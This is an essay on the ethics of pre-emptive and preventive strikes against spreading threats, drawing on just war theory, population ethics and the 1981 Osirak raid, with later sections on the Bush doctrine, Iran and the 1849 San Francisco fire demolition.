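# Destroying a threat before it can spread to other worlds: when a pre-emptive strike is justified, and how much unknown future victims count

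## What has to be settled before a strike on a spreading threat

Sometimes the surest way to stop a threat from spreading is to destroy it where it is, and sometimes that means killing people who live nearby. Philosophers have worked on parts of this problem in separate fields. Just war theory, which asks when and how states may fight, covers attacks on an enemy who has not yet attacked. The ethics of killing covers the rights of bystanders. Population ethics, which studies how to weigh lives that our choices may bring about or prevent, is relevant because a spreading threat may kill most of its victims long after the people who decided how to respond are dead.

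An invented case combines all of these issues in one decision. A lethal organism has taken hold on a planet where many people are still alive. Ships could carry it to ten other worlds. A weapon can destroy the planet today, killing the organism and everyone who lives there.

That is too thin a description to decide anything on. Whoever controls the weapon needs answers to four questions:

1. Can the threat reach anyone else?
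2. Who would its victims be?
3. Whom does the strike kill, and are they liable, meaning that they have lost their protection against attack through their own conduct?
4. Would anything less destructive do?

The reach of a threat is the probability that it spreads to places it has not yet harmed. If the planet has no working ships and nobody can build one, reach is zero and the threat is contained, so the organism can kill only people whom the weapon would also kill. If ships leave every day, reach may be close to one. Between these extremes, a decision needs numbers, and the reach test combines them in an inequality that also arises in cases of city fires and hijacked airliners.

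### Acting before the harm arrives

The organism has not yet killed anyone on the ten worlds, so any strike to protect them would come before it has harmed them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the standard terms in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*. Defence is force against an attack in progress, pre-emption is force against an attack that is about to happen, and prevention is force against a harm expected later.

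*Do states have a right to pre-emptive self-defence?* (Blunt, 2025), written after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities that June, uses two everyday examples to distinguish pre-emption from prevention. If your neighbour cocks his fist during an argument and you hit him first, that is pre-emption. If you hear rumours that he means to punch you some day, so you knock on his door and punch him in the face, that is prevention, which most people like much less. In the planet's case, firing the weapon as an infected crew boards its ship would be pre-emption, while firing it because the inhabitants might build ships in thirty years would be prevention.

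McMahan argues that the timing of a threat matters mostly as evidence of how likely the harm is. A man who is already swinging at you will very probably hit you, whereas a man who might swing next year may change his mind. But an attacker can collapse with a kidney stone mid-attack, and a distant threat can be close to certain. In McMahan's Paralysis Case, an illness will leave you helpless in about a week. Your enemy has told you he will kill you then, and you have read the plan in his diary. He has persuaded the police that you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. The attack is not imminent, but if you wait you will lose every means of defence.

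As with this enemy, destroying one planet achieves very little once ships have scattered the organism over ten worlds. But unlike the enemy, the organism cannot repent, so the usual argument for giving an attacker time to reconsider does not apply to it. That argument does apply to the people who would fly the ships.

### The people under the weapon

Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) lists four conditions that philosophers generally place on self-defence: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there are grounds for preferring the defender's interests to the target's, the force is proportionate, and the force is necessary. The second condition is difficult here, because anyone justifying the strike must give grounds for preferring the people of the ten worlds to the people of the planet.

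In ordinary cases, liability justifies defensive harm. If someone attacks you with a knife and you break his arm, you do him no wrong, because by attacking you he lost his right not to be harmed in this way by you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), he also has no standing to complain, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. Philosophers disagree about which conduct makes someone liable, and they disagree most sharply over the Osirak reactor.

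The people on the planet differ widely in how liable they are. Someone who bred the organism and released it on purpose is liable on almost any theory. A pilot who carries it unknowingly is closer to a standard example in the literature, in which the wind blows a person down a well onto someone trapped at the bottom. She has done nothing, but she will kill him unless he kills her first. Some philosophers think he may kill her, and others reply that she bears no more responsibility than a bystander. Everyone else on the planet, including the children, is a bystander, and most of them would never board a ship.

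A strike on these people could be justified only as a lesser evil, which means that harming people who are not liable is permissible because it averts a much greater harm. In the usual illustration, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it kills one workman. The workman did nothing to lose his right to life. Lazar (2016), in *Notes to War*, describes such rights as "overridden but not lost". Because the right persists, a small net saving of lives is not enough to justify the killing. McMahan, in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, asks that the killing be necessary to prevent something "vastly worse". The victim, or whoever survives him, also has a claim to compensation.

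McMahan's Future Killer Case shows the difference between the two justifications. Doctors find that carriers of a certain gene combination have a more than ninety-nine per cent chance of becoming serial killers, even with treatment, and that a five-year-old boy has it. He torments animals and bullies his playmates, but he has committed no offence. McMahan allows that locking him away for life might be permissible, as a kind of quarantine. It would still wrong him, because he has done nothing to make himself liable, and those who lock him up would owe him as normal and happy a life as they could arrange. The planet's inhabitants have at least as strong a claim as the boy not to be harmed, since most of them would never carry the organism anywhere. A strike that destroys the planet would also leave few of them, perhaps none, to compensate.

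A strike is proportionate only if the harm it does is not excessive relative to the harm it averts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. Using it would be disproportionate, so Victoria has to accept the slap even though Angela is in the wrong.

McMahan divides proportionality into a narrow test and a wide one because the measure differs for liable and innocent people. Narrow proportionality limits what one may do to liable people, but it allows a lot. To save one innocent person from a murderous gang, a defender may kill several of the gang, perhaps very many. Wide proportionality, which limits what one may do to people who are not liable, is strict. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan considers a case where saving one victim from an attacker would also kill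 one bystander. The defence is disproportionate in the wide sense because the bystander's death is not substantially less bad than the death it prevents. A strike on the planet has to pass this strict test for nearly everyone it kills, so on these theories it is not enough that there are more people on the ten worlds than on the planet. None of the theories gives a precise figure for how large the margin has to be.

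Necessity is the condition that no less harmful way of averting the threat would work. If you can stop a killer by breaking his arm, you may not shoot him. The judgment is harder when the milder method is less reliable. If killing the attacker gives a 0.9 chance of saving the victim's life and breaking his arm gives 0.1, most people would say that killing is necessary. If breaking his arm gives 0.7, many will hesitate. A strike on an infected planet raises the same problem. A blockade, a vaccine or an order grounding every ship would be less harmful, but each has some chance of failing, and the weapon may have almost none.

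The reason so few options remain also matters. A victim who has a taser and a gun, destroys the taser, and then shoots his attacker dead can hardly claim that he had no alternative. Something similar might apply to a government that had decades to build quarantine stations and never did, though this is less plausible the more the stations would have cost.

### Four ways for a victim to be unknown

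The harm done by a strike has to be weighed against the deaths the organism would cause if nobody fired. The people it would kill can be unknown in at least four ways, and a reason to give one kind of unknown victim less weight may not apply to another.

Some victims will exist whatever we do and are merely unidentified, because we cannot say which people will be harmed. Norman Daniels, in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, contrasts a man lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular corner with the unknown person who can be expected, from traffic records, to be in a similar crash tomorrow. If the ten worlds have cities on them now, the organism's first victims there are like tomorrow's crash victim.

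People treat identified and unidentified victims differently. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that many people will send small donations for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, while few will give money to stop a hospital system from decaying and letting slightly more people die. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) examines the main philosophical defences of this preference and finds them unconvincing. It also separates degrees of ignorance about who the victim is. Sometimes we learn afterwards who the person was, sometimes there is an answer that we lack the means to find, and sometimes there may be no answer at all. After a mass vaccination, for example, nothing settles who would have died without it. Much the same would hold after a successful strike, so the people it saved could never find out who they were.

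Harm to people far in the future is harder to predict, which can lower the estimate of a threat's reach. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a selection from his book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that distance in time makes no other moral difference. He imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, and thinks the delay is no excuse. Economists often discount future harms at a fixed yearly rate. If the rate is five per cent, a billion deaths five centuries from now matter less than a single death next year. Parfit thinks that result is reason enough to reject the practice.

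Other victims are identity-dependent, meaning that different people would exist in their place if we acted otherwise. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell, so if our parents had conceived a child a month or more later, that child would have been somebody else. A large change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children, and Parfit reckons that after a century or two, nobody in the community would have been born without the change. Suppose the ten worlds trade and intermarry with the planet we would destroy. Destroying it would be such a change, so a woman whom the organism would kill on one of those worlds three hundred years from now would never have been born if the weapon had fired, and somebody else would have lived instead.

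Three cases in Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) help clarify this. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will live to eighty with a painless treatment but die at forty without it. It is the same child either way. Clare is not pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Sarah can only have children who will die at forty, so she must choose between having such a child and having none.

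Clare's children are identity-dependent. Most people think she ought to wait, but the child she has by not waiting cannot complain, because its life is worth living and it would not have existed had she waited. This is the non-identity problem, and it comes up again with the Climate War. McMahan applies it to war in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*. It also affects liability, because on the usual view people become liable by threatening to wrong somebody, and a captain whose recklessness will kill only identity-dependent people may be wronging no one. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, would drop the requirement that somebody be wronged and ask only whether the act is impermissible, all things considered.

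Sarah's child is contingent, meaning that it will exist only if she acts in a certain way, and nobody will take its place if she does not. *How important is population ethics* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, gives an even simpler example in Linda, the happy daughter Lucia and Leo would have had if they had ever met. The victims in the planet case would be contingent if the ten worlds were empty and only people from the infected planet would ever settle them. The organism would travel with the settlers and kill many of their descendants. The weapon would prevent those deaths by preventing those lives. Does that count as saving anyone? The philosopher Jan Narveson famously said that we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people". Whether we should be neutral about making unhappy people is a separate question, and a harder one for this view.

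Finally, a victim may already exist on a world we know nothing about. Suppose nobody has surveyed three of the ten worlds. They may be barren, or they may hold billions of beings, possibly nothing like us. In Parfit's example, an archer shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger. If he should have known that someone might be there, he is guilty of gross negligence, even though he could not have identified the victim.

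These strangers differ from the crash victim because their number may be zero. The estimate needs the chance that anyone is there and the chance that the organism arrives. But Parfit's puzzle about identity mostly does not apply to them. On a world with no contact with ours, the same couples will have the same children until the day the ship lands, whether or not the weapon fires. So even its unborn inhabitants are essentially the same people either way.

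### Where the cases come from

The planet case can have almost any answer, depending on how one fills in the missing details. Each of the eight cases below fills them in differently, in a way that changes the answer to one of the four questions.

Three of the cases differ in who dies in the strike. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the question was whether a state that had not yet attacked could be liable to be attacked. With burning cities and hijacked airliners, the strike may destroy what would be lost anyway. In the story of Huygens, an inhabited star system, people die because they live on the only route the threat could take.

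Three more cases differ in who the victims are. In the Climate War, killing now would protect people not yet born. The Babyeaters are an alien species whose victims will exist only if the species survives. When humanity is the expanding threat, the victims may be strangers on worlds that nobody has visited.

The Formics and the planet Lusitania, both from novels, bear on whether something milder than destruction would be enough, and on what happens when the people who strike have misjudged the threat. The last case is about how far a threat can reach, and involves space settlements that could set off a catastrophe nobody could then stop.

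Many of the cases here are fictional because no real strike has involved another world. History includes many attacks on states and a fair number of buildings blown up to stop fires, but no example of a weapon destroying a whole inhabited place to protect another. An important drawback of fiction is that an author can stipulate what a threat will do, whereas people deciding about real threats have to predict it. McMahan suggests testing how well people predict by going back to last year's newspapers and counting how many forecasts about the behaviour of states came true.

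## Osirak: attacking a state before it attacks

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s flew over Jordan and Saudi Arabia and bombed a nuclear reactor, known to the French as Osirak, that French engineers were building for Iraq just outside Baghdad. The bombing lasted less than two minutes, and every aircraft returned. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been about to use one. The raid was therefore preventive rather than pre-emptive, and Israel's critics objected on that ground. One speaker in the UN Security Council said there had been no legitimate self-defence, because Israel was "in no way facing an imminent attack".

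### Why Israel would not wait

The day after the raid, Israel's government explained it in a statement to the UN, the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It said reliable sources had shown that the reactor was designed to make Hiroshima-sized bombs for use against Israel, and that it would start up at the beginning of July or September. It argued that bombing the reactor after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of residents. It said no Israeli government could contemplate this, so Israel would have had to let Iraq make its bombs. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, called the raid "the last opportunity" in remarks collected in Time's *From the Soul*.

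So the loss of the means of defence was imminent, but the attack itself might have been years away. In McMahan's Paralysis Case, likewise, your enemy will strike only once illness has left you helpless. In both cases the argument for acting now works only if an attack really is coming, and Israel's evidence of one was weaker than Begin made it sound.

According to Time's *Attack*, Begin defended the strike by reading out an Iraqi statement from a Baghdad newspaper, issued after Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, that the reactor was meant for use "against the Zionist enemy" and not against Iran. McMahan relies on the same sentence. But later in June 1981, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics* cited an Israeli newspaper's report that the foreign ministry had told its missions abroad to stop attributing such a threat to Saddam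 Hussein, because officials had no proof he had made it. Begin had also described a secret underground bomb factory, but Israeli military experts had no information about one.

The evidence that Iraq wanted a bomb was better. In September 1975 Saddam, then vice president, publicly called the purchase of the reactor the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had also refused to sign the 1949 armistice agreements, so it was still formally at war with Israel. And because it had so much oil, it had little need for a reactor to generate electricity.

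It is unclear whether this reactor could have supplied the bomb. Political scientist Dan Reiter's 2005 paper *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reviews the technical record. Iraq had asked France for a type of reactor that would have yielded plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France sold it a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. The Israelis estimated its output at about 8 kilograms a year, the French at 4, the Iraqis at 2 and the CIA at 1. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have had enough for its first in under eight months at Israel's estimated rate, and in five years at the CIA's. Begin spoke of three to five bombs "in the near future", but at the CIA's rate the plutonium for three would have taken fifteen years.

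Iraq would also have had to hide any diversion of plutonium. Reiter reports that diverting enough for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, in a building where French technicians worked every day and filed daily reports. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped. Roger Richter, a former inspector, argued that Iraq could shut the inspectors out, as it had done for a few months after the Iranian raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site during those months and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

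### Who died

McMahan mistakenly writes that Israel destroyed the reactor "without causing casualties". He calls this an important feature of the example because it means that Israel attacked no innocent people, intentionally or otherwise.

The first casualty reports were confused. Israel announced that no foreign experts had been hurt. A US situation report of 8 June, now in the National Security Archive (1981), cites the Italian ambassador in Baghdad as reporting some Iraqi casualties but no French or Italian ones. A week after the raid, a news agency's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor June 7, 1981* reported that the Israelis were now saying up to three people had died, one of them a French technician. Later accounts, such as The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), put the dead at ten or more Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. How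 the soldiers died is less clear. The Aviationist's *Operation Opera* (2017) reports that Iraqi gunners hit one of their own positions while firing at the last jet.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later went into exile, wrote that the other French staff had arranged a meeting away from the site that day and pleaded with the Frenchman not to be at the reactor. If that is true, some of them knew the attack was coming. But Hamza is a disputed witness, and a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with him came to think that he exaggerated.

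A year later, McMahan (2007) put the point more carefully in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, saying only that the Israelis meant to destroy a facility and timed the attack to avoid casualties as far as possible. That is right, and it matters morally because the pilots did not need anyone to die. But the deaths still need a justification. Working on a reactor under an inspected contract is a weak reason to think the French technician had lost his right not to be killed. If he had not lost it, his death can be justified only as a lesser evil.

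On paper, the raid passes that test easily. Suppose, for illustration, that an Iraqi bomb would have killed 100,000 people, and that Iraq first had to extract the plutonium unnoticed, then build a working weapon, and then decide to use it. If each step had even odds, the chance of an attack was one in eight, and the expected loss was 12,500 lives. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance gives an expected loss of 100 lives, compared with the eleven people killed in the raid. The weak point in Israel's case is therefore the assumption that the raid would remove the risk, rather than proportionality. A raid might leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

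### What the raid did to Iraq's weapons programme

For a long time most people in Washington thought the raid had worked. Dick Cheney, as defence secretary, thanked the pilots after the 1991 Gulf War. Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing", as quoted by USC Dornsife. In 1990, as American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia, Israeli specialists told the Los Angeles Times that without the raid Iraq would already have had enough plutonium for weapons (*'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*).

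Reiter thinks that the raid did not slow Iraq's nuclear programme much and may have speeded it up. Saddam had kept his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, locked up since 1979. Three months after the raid he brought Jafar back to work and told him that Iraq could not hold Israel off without a deterrent. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It also became secret. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," Jafar said, and he persuaded Saddam not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could go on confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere.

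Jeremy Tamsett makes the best argument that the raid worked. He credits it for Iraq having no bomb in 1991, because losing the reactor forced the Iraqis to give up plutonium and enrich uranium, which they found much harder. Reiter objects that Tamsett assumes an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times Israel's estimate. He adds that in 1991 the Iraqis had still not solved the problems of building a weapon, such as making the explosive lenses, which they would have faced with either material. By August 1990 they did have a working centrifuge and plans for a thousand more.

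Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, falls between these two positions. She argues that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. She concludes that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk that the target gets the bomb.

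Neither scholar thinks the raid ended the threat. Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections and sanctions that followed ended it. Those happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which no one in 1981 could have counted on.

Begin could not have drawn on much of Reiter's evidence, which comes from memoirs by Iraqi scientists that appeared some twenty years later. The raid therefore looks better on the evidence of 1981 than it does now. But Begin did know that a hundred or more foreign experts were at the reactor, since he planned the raid around their day off. He also knew that France had elected a new president in May, François Mitterrand, who was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports. Pressing Mitterrand for safer fuel and tighter inspection would have killed nobody and might have worked, so the raid may not have been necessary. France did insist on a fuel much less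 useful for weapons by that December, though some experts think the raid itself made France firmer.

### How someone can be liable before attacking

McMahan counts Osirak as a very strong candidate for legitimate prevention. His argument in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* starts from the observation that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. Even someone who stops a beating halfway through prevents only the remaining blows. Prevention and ordinary defence therefore have the same aim, which is why he treats imminence mainly as evidence.

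The law also requires an attack to be imminent because a victim who has time is expected to go to the police. For this reason, courts have refused to recognise self-defence when a battered woman killed her husband in his sleep, even where they accepted that her fear for her life was reasonable. McMahan points out that this reasoning fails when the police cannot or will not help, as in the Paralysis Case, and a threatened state is often in that position.

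McMahan then raises an objection to his own view. Strong evidence that someone will attack does not show that the person has done anything to lose his protection, and the boy in the Future Killer Case has done nothing to lose his. Even if confining the boy is permissible, he adds, it would be wrong to kill him merely because killing is more reliable.

On the traditional theory of just war, this objection rules out preventive war. Soldiers become legitimate targets by posing a threat, and before a war starts they pose none. Michael Walzer, the most influential modern writer in that tradition, says that going to war over merely prospective hostility means attacking soldiers who are doing nothing illegitimate. McMahan rejects the traditional test. He thinks people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, which they can be long before they attack anyone.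 He describes three ways this can happen.

**A prior offence.** Suppose a drunk, violently jealous husband is holding his wife captive. In two days the army will ship him abroad for a year, and she reasonably fears that he will kill her before he goes. Killing him just to escape two days of captivity would be disproportionate, but McMahan thinks that the captivity and the threat to her life together could justify killing him while he sleeps. The offence has to be connected to the future attack, so cheating on his taxes would not count. McMahan suggests that Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships in 1967 worked in the same way. The closure was too small a wrong to justify a war, but it made Egypt liable to attack because it was part of a larger threat. The jurist Hugo Grotius made a similar argument in the seventeenth century, writing that a state may forestall distant violence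 only indirectly, by punishing a crime that has already begun.

**Preparation.** In the Paralysis Case, the enemy has planned your killing in his diary. This resembles the crime of conspiracy, where the law punishes people for planning an offence they have not yet carried out. McMahan puts Osirak in this category, but the fit is not very good. Iraq in 1981 was more like a neighbour who hates you and is trying to buy a gun. Israel had found a reactor that might one day help a hostile government make a weapon, not a plan to attack. States also build nuclear weapons to deter each other, and Saddam gave Jafar that reason, although by then Israel had bombed the reactor.

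**Intention alone.** Now suppose the enemy has made no preparations but has decided to kill you once you are paralysed, and out of vanity tells you so. McMahan thinks even this makes him liable to attack, because forming the intention greatly increased your risk of being murdered. *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, a later chapter, extends the claim to someone who is still making up his mind. If his deliberations raise your chance of being murdered from almost nothing to ten per cent, and you can intervene only now, McMahan thinks he should bear that risk rather than you. The usual reply is that he deserves the opportunity to change his mind, but McMahan does not see why an innocent person should face a higher risk of death to give him one. He admits that the point is mostly theoretical, since no instrument can detect intentions.

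### Soldiers who know nothing of the plan

Leaders engage in all three kinds of conduct, but a preventive war kills soldiers. While a government is still plotting, its troops are training on their bases, unaware of its plans, and McMahan gives several reasons why they mostly cannot be liable. Being ready to obey orders is not enough to make them liable, because nearly all soldiers are, and Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most civilians are too. Volunteers may bear some responsibility for having signed up, but conscripts bear very little. Some troops will have left the army before the planned attack. McMahan concluded in 2006 that a preventive war would mean intentionally attacking many people who, like the boy, have done nothing to deserve it. Only the prospect of disaster could override their rights, and the case of Huygens will take that possibility to its limit.

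McMahan has since moved some way from this. In the later chapter, soldiers who know nothing of the plan can be liable if they chose to join, if they would obey an order to fight, and if their government is in fact going to order them into an unjust war. The requirement that they chose to join excludes schoolchildren whom the army will call up in a few years. It does not exclude most conscripts. McMahan now stresses that nearly all of them chose to serve rather than face the penalty, and that pressure reduces their blame without removing all their responsibility. He compares them to a careful driver whose car goes out of control through a freak event and heads for a pedestrian. She has done nothing wrong, but she chose to drive, knowing that driving carries some risk to others. McMahan thinks the pedestrian is permitted to kill her to save himself.

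The obvious objection is that this makes liability a matter of luck. Two young women could enlist on opposite sides of a border, for the same admirable reasons and on the same evidence. If one government then secretly plans a war of aggression, its recruit becomes a legitimate target and the other does not. McMahan replies that bad luck alone would not make her liable, and that she also chose to enlist. But the other woman made the same choice, so the difference between them is still luck. Anyone who rejects his verdict on the driver will reject this one too.

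Some of the soldiers would never have fought, because they would have retired or refused, but an attacker cannot tell which ones. McMahan compares them to hostages whom the enemy has dressed in its own uniforms. A pilot who bombs a column containing such hostages does not intend their deaths, even though he can't pick them out, but he must still consider whether the bombing would kill too many of them. On this argument, an attacker could justify most of the killing in a preventive war on the grounds that those soldiers are liable to attack, and the rest as a side effect.

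The Iraqi soldiers who died at Osirak were at a site that Iran had bombed nine months earlier. On McMahan's later view, they were liable to be killed only if Iraq really was going to order them into an unjust war, and nobody has shown that it was. If it was not, their deaths, like the French technician's, were harm to people who had kept their rights.

### How sure an attacker has to be

Randall Dipert thinks that almost everything turns on evidence. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, holds that a preventive attack is permissible when five conditions hold:

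1. The threat to the nation's existence is substantial.
2. There will eventually be an attack.
3. That attack will be unjustified.
4. Waiting seriously increases the risk.
5. The government has strong, objective evidence for each of the other four.

Dipert imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. The delivery man tells you that this neighbour has received a mortar, against which you have no defence. The police will not help, and you do not know whether the neighbour will fire it tomorrow or next month. Dipert thinks you would be justified in striking first.

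He also thinks that governments are getting better at knowing when an attack is coming. In the past, a ruler might go to war because of a hand-carried letter, possibly forged, reporting an attack on a distant province. A state with satellites and intercepted messages may have better evidence of a future attack than that ruler had of a past one. This argument works well for troop movements and missile sites but less well for reactors, because a satellite photograph of a reactor doesn't show whether a government has decided to use what it produces for weapons.

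David Luban fears that if every state claimed this permission, wars would become "frequent and too routine". McMahan shares the worry, because a state could use the claim that a rival will attack some day as a pretext for almost any war, and each side would then have a reason to strike first. (Mutual fear between two armed parties is covered in the case about humanity's expansion.) But Luban doubts that states are moral equals, as persons are, so he leaves room for a rule that is stricter towards some states than others.

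Dipert tried to test the worry with computer simulations in which players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other or hold back. Some played tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move. Others, the preventive players, often struck first when the opponent was about to attack, and sometimes did so by mistake. They often did better than the tit-for-tat players, and with some settings total destruction was lower too. Total destruction rose when mistaken strikes went much above ten per cent, though Dipert warns that this threshold is very sensitive to the numbers he chose. A more basic problem is that the program used the opponent's actual next move to trigger the preventive strikes. Governments have to guess, and they may well be wrong more than one time in ten. Dipert's players also do not respond to a strike by starting a bigger weapons programme, as Saddam did.

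Dipert judges the raid on Osirak permissible if Israel had reliable intelligence that Iraq would eventually launch an unjust nuclear attack, though his judgment also depends on the state of the reactor and the risk of escalation. The hardest of these conditions to establish is that Iraq would attack. Israel had evidence that Iraq was hostile and trying to get a nuclear weapon, and inferred from this that it would use one. Similar inferences have been wrong before. In 1953 most of President Eisenhower's advisers believed that the Soviet Union was bound to attack once it had thermonuclear weapons. Eisenhower thought that it could be deterred, and he was right. According to Dipert, Walzer thought the Israeli raid justified, even though his conditions for striking first include manifest preparation by the enemy and a reason not to wait.

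Some writers would prefer to drop the question of timing. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, by Ezekiel Vergara, compares a state that has a five per cent chance of being attacked by its neighbour in three days with one that has a ninety-five per cent chance of being attacked in ten years. Each can defend itself only by striking now. Most people would find it easier to justify a strike by the second state, even though the attack it faces is further away. Vergara therefore defines pre-emption as a response to a highly certain threat and prevention as a response to an uncertain one, and concludes that prevention never justifies war.

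The examples are persuasive, but they equally support McMahan's more modest claim that an attack's closeness in time is evidence of its likelihood. Vergara redefines prevention as force against unlikely threats, which makes it easy to condemn. He also leaves out how bad the threatened harm is, though a five per cent chance that an enemy will destroy a city is worse than a ninety-five per cent chance that it will seize an empty island. He does not say how certain an attack must be to justify pre-emption. On his terms, the Osirak raid was pre-emption if an Iraqi nuclear attack was nearly certain and unjustified prevention if it was merely possible. The record suggests it was merely possible, so Vergara should probably condemn the raid that McMahan defends.

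### The Bush doctrine and the war in Iraq

The United States government cared less about the distinction. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, it announced that it would "act preemptively" even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. This policy became known as the Bush doctrine, after President George W. Bush. McMahan thinks the government was claiming a right to prevention under a more respectable name. When critics said that Iraq had posed no imminent threat before the invasion of March 2003, Cheney, by then vice president, asked, "Since when have terrorists and tyrants announced their intentions?" According to Reiter, belief in such strikes rested largely on the supposed success at Osirak.

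McMahan objects that the official reasons for attacking Iraq would also have justified attacks on the United States. Iraq supposedly had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening the United States. All of this was true of the United States with respect to Iraq, Iran or North Korea, but nobody in Washington thought that those countries could therefore attack it. McMahan allows that if Iraq had possessed such weapons, in breach of the 1991 ceasefire, that might have been the kind of prior offence that makes a state liable to attack. It did not possess them, and he says there was no good reason to think it did.

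Dipert disagrees about the evidence. He thinks it was highly rational, though mistaken, to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons. But he doubts that chemical weapons were a serious enough threat, and the evidence for nuclear or biological weapons almost certainly fell short of what he requires. He adds that a government probably lacks enough evidence if it cannot persuade like-minded states that have their own intelligence services. Israel did badly by that standard in 1981, when even the United States condemned the raid, though governments may have objected because the raid was illegal rather than because they doubted the danger.

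### Iran

After the Osirak strike, Israel adopted the Begin Doctrine, which the Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981* describes as a commitment to do whatever is necessary to keep nuclear arms from any hostile government in the Middle East. Israeli aircraft destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in Operation Rising Lion, and the United States bombed them as well. The stated aim was again to stop an enemy from building the bomb. The United States later led a longer war against Iran.

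The now-or-never argument for striking Osirak is harder to make for Iran. Osirak had a start-up date, after which bombing it would have contaminated Baghdad with radioactive material. An enrichment plant has no such date, because it does not contain the fission products that build up in a running reactor. Iran's programme is also harder to destroy in one raid. Reiter wrote in 2005 that Iran was among the states that had learned from Osirak to disperse and hide their facilities.

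Critics of the Osirak strike have mostly pointed to its effect on Saddam. Marion Messmer cited Osirak as a warning against miscalculation in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024), six months before Israel's strikes on Iran. *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), written in the first days of the fighting, predicts that the attack could make an Iranian bomb inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* gives this prediction some general support. It finds that discriminate strikes may halt a programme for a time but can make matters worse when the target already has advanced nuclear capabilities, and Iran's programme in 2025 was much further along than Iraq's in 1981. Still, a forecast made during a war is weak evidence, for the same reason that forecasts of an enemy's attack are.

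Israel's opening strikes in 2025 also differed in their targets, deliberately killing senior Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists. McMahan wrote in 2006 that a preventive attack could not normally reach the planners, so an attacker who can reach them avoids part of his objection. Whether the planners are liable to be killed then depends on whether they really were preparing an unjust attack, and working on a weapon that might serve as a deterrent does not prove that they were. In a longer war the rest of the objection applies again, because Iran conscripts its young men, and those who die on their bases are in the position McMahan describes, whatever their leaders were planning.

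None of these dangers could spread on its own. An Iraqi bomb would have gone where an Iraqi government sent it, and Begin thought that would be Israel. Its victims would mostly have been people already living there, so he did not need to ask how to count people whose existence might depend on his choice. Because the threat depended on a ruler's decisions, other governments could try to bargain with him or deter him. A fire or a disease spreads without anyone deciding that it should, and it may reach places that nobody had thought to defend.

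## City fires and hijacked airliners: destroying what may be lost anyway

On 24 December 1849, a fire was burning through San Francisco towards a house and store owned by Pascal Surocco and others. They were still carrying out their goods when John Geary, the city's alcalde, or chief magistrate, blew up the building with gunpowder to stop the fire. The fire reached the site within minutes and burned past it. The owners sued Geary for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500.

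In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that someone who destroys a house in good faith, and under apparent necessity, to stop a fire does not have to pay the owner. The judges compared Geary to a shipwrecked man who keeps a plank that cannot hold two, and to a crew that throws cargo overboard in a storm. Without such a rule, they wrote, "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin" to protect a building that was going to burn anyway. The owners would have saved more of their goods if Geary had waited, but the judges thought such delays would too often make it useless to blow up a building.

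Lawyers call this principle public necessity. It allows anyone, official or not, to destroy property without the owner's consent to avert a public disaster. The person on the spot must judge whether the destruction is necessary, and is liable for trespass if there was no apparent or actual necessity. Geary's demolition did not stop the fire, but nobody blamed him for that. His lawyers argued that a captain who throws goods overboard in a gale does not become liable if the gale then dies down.

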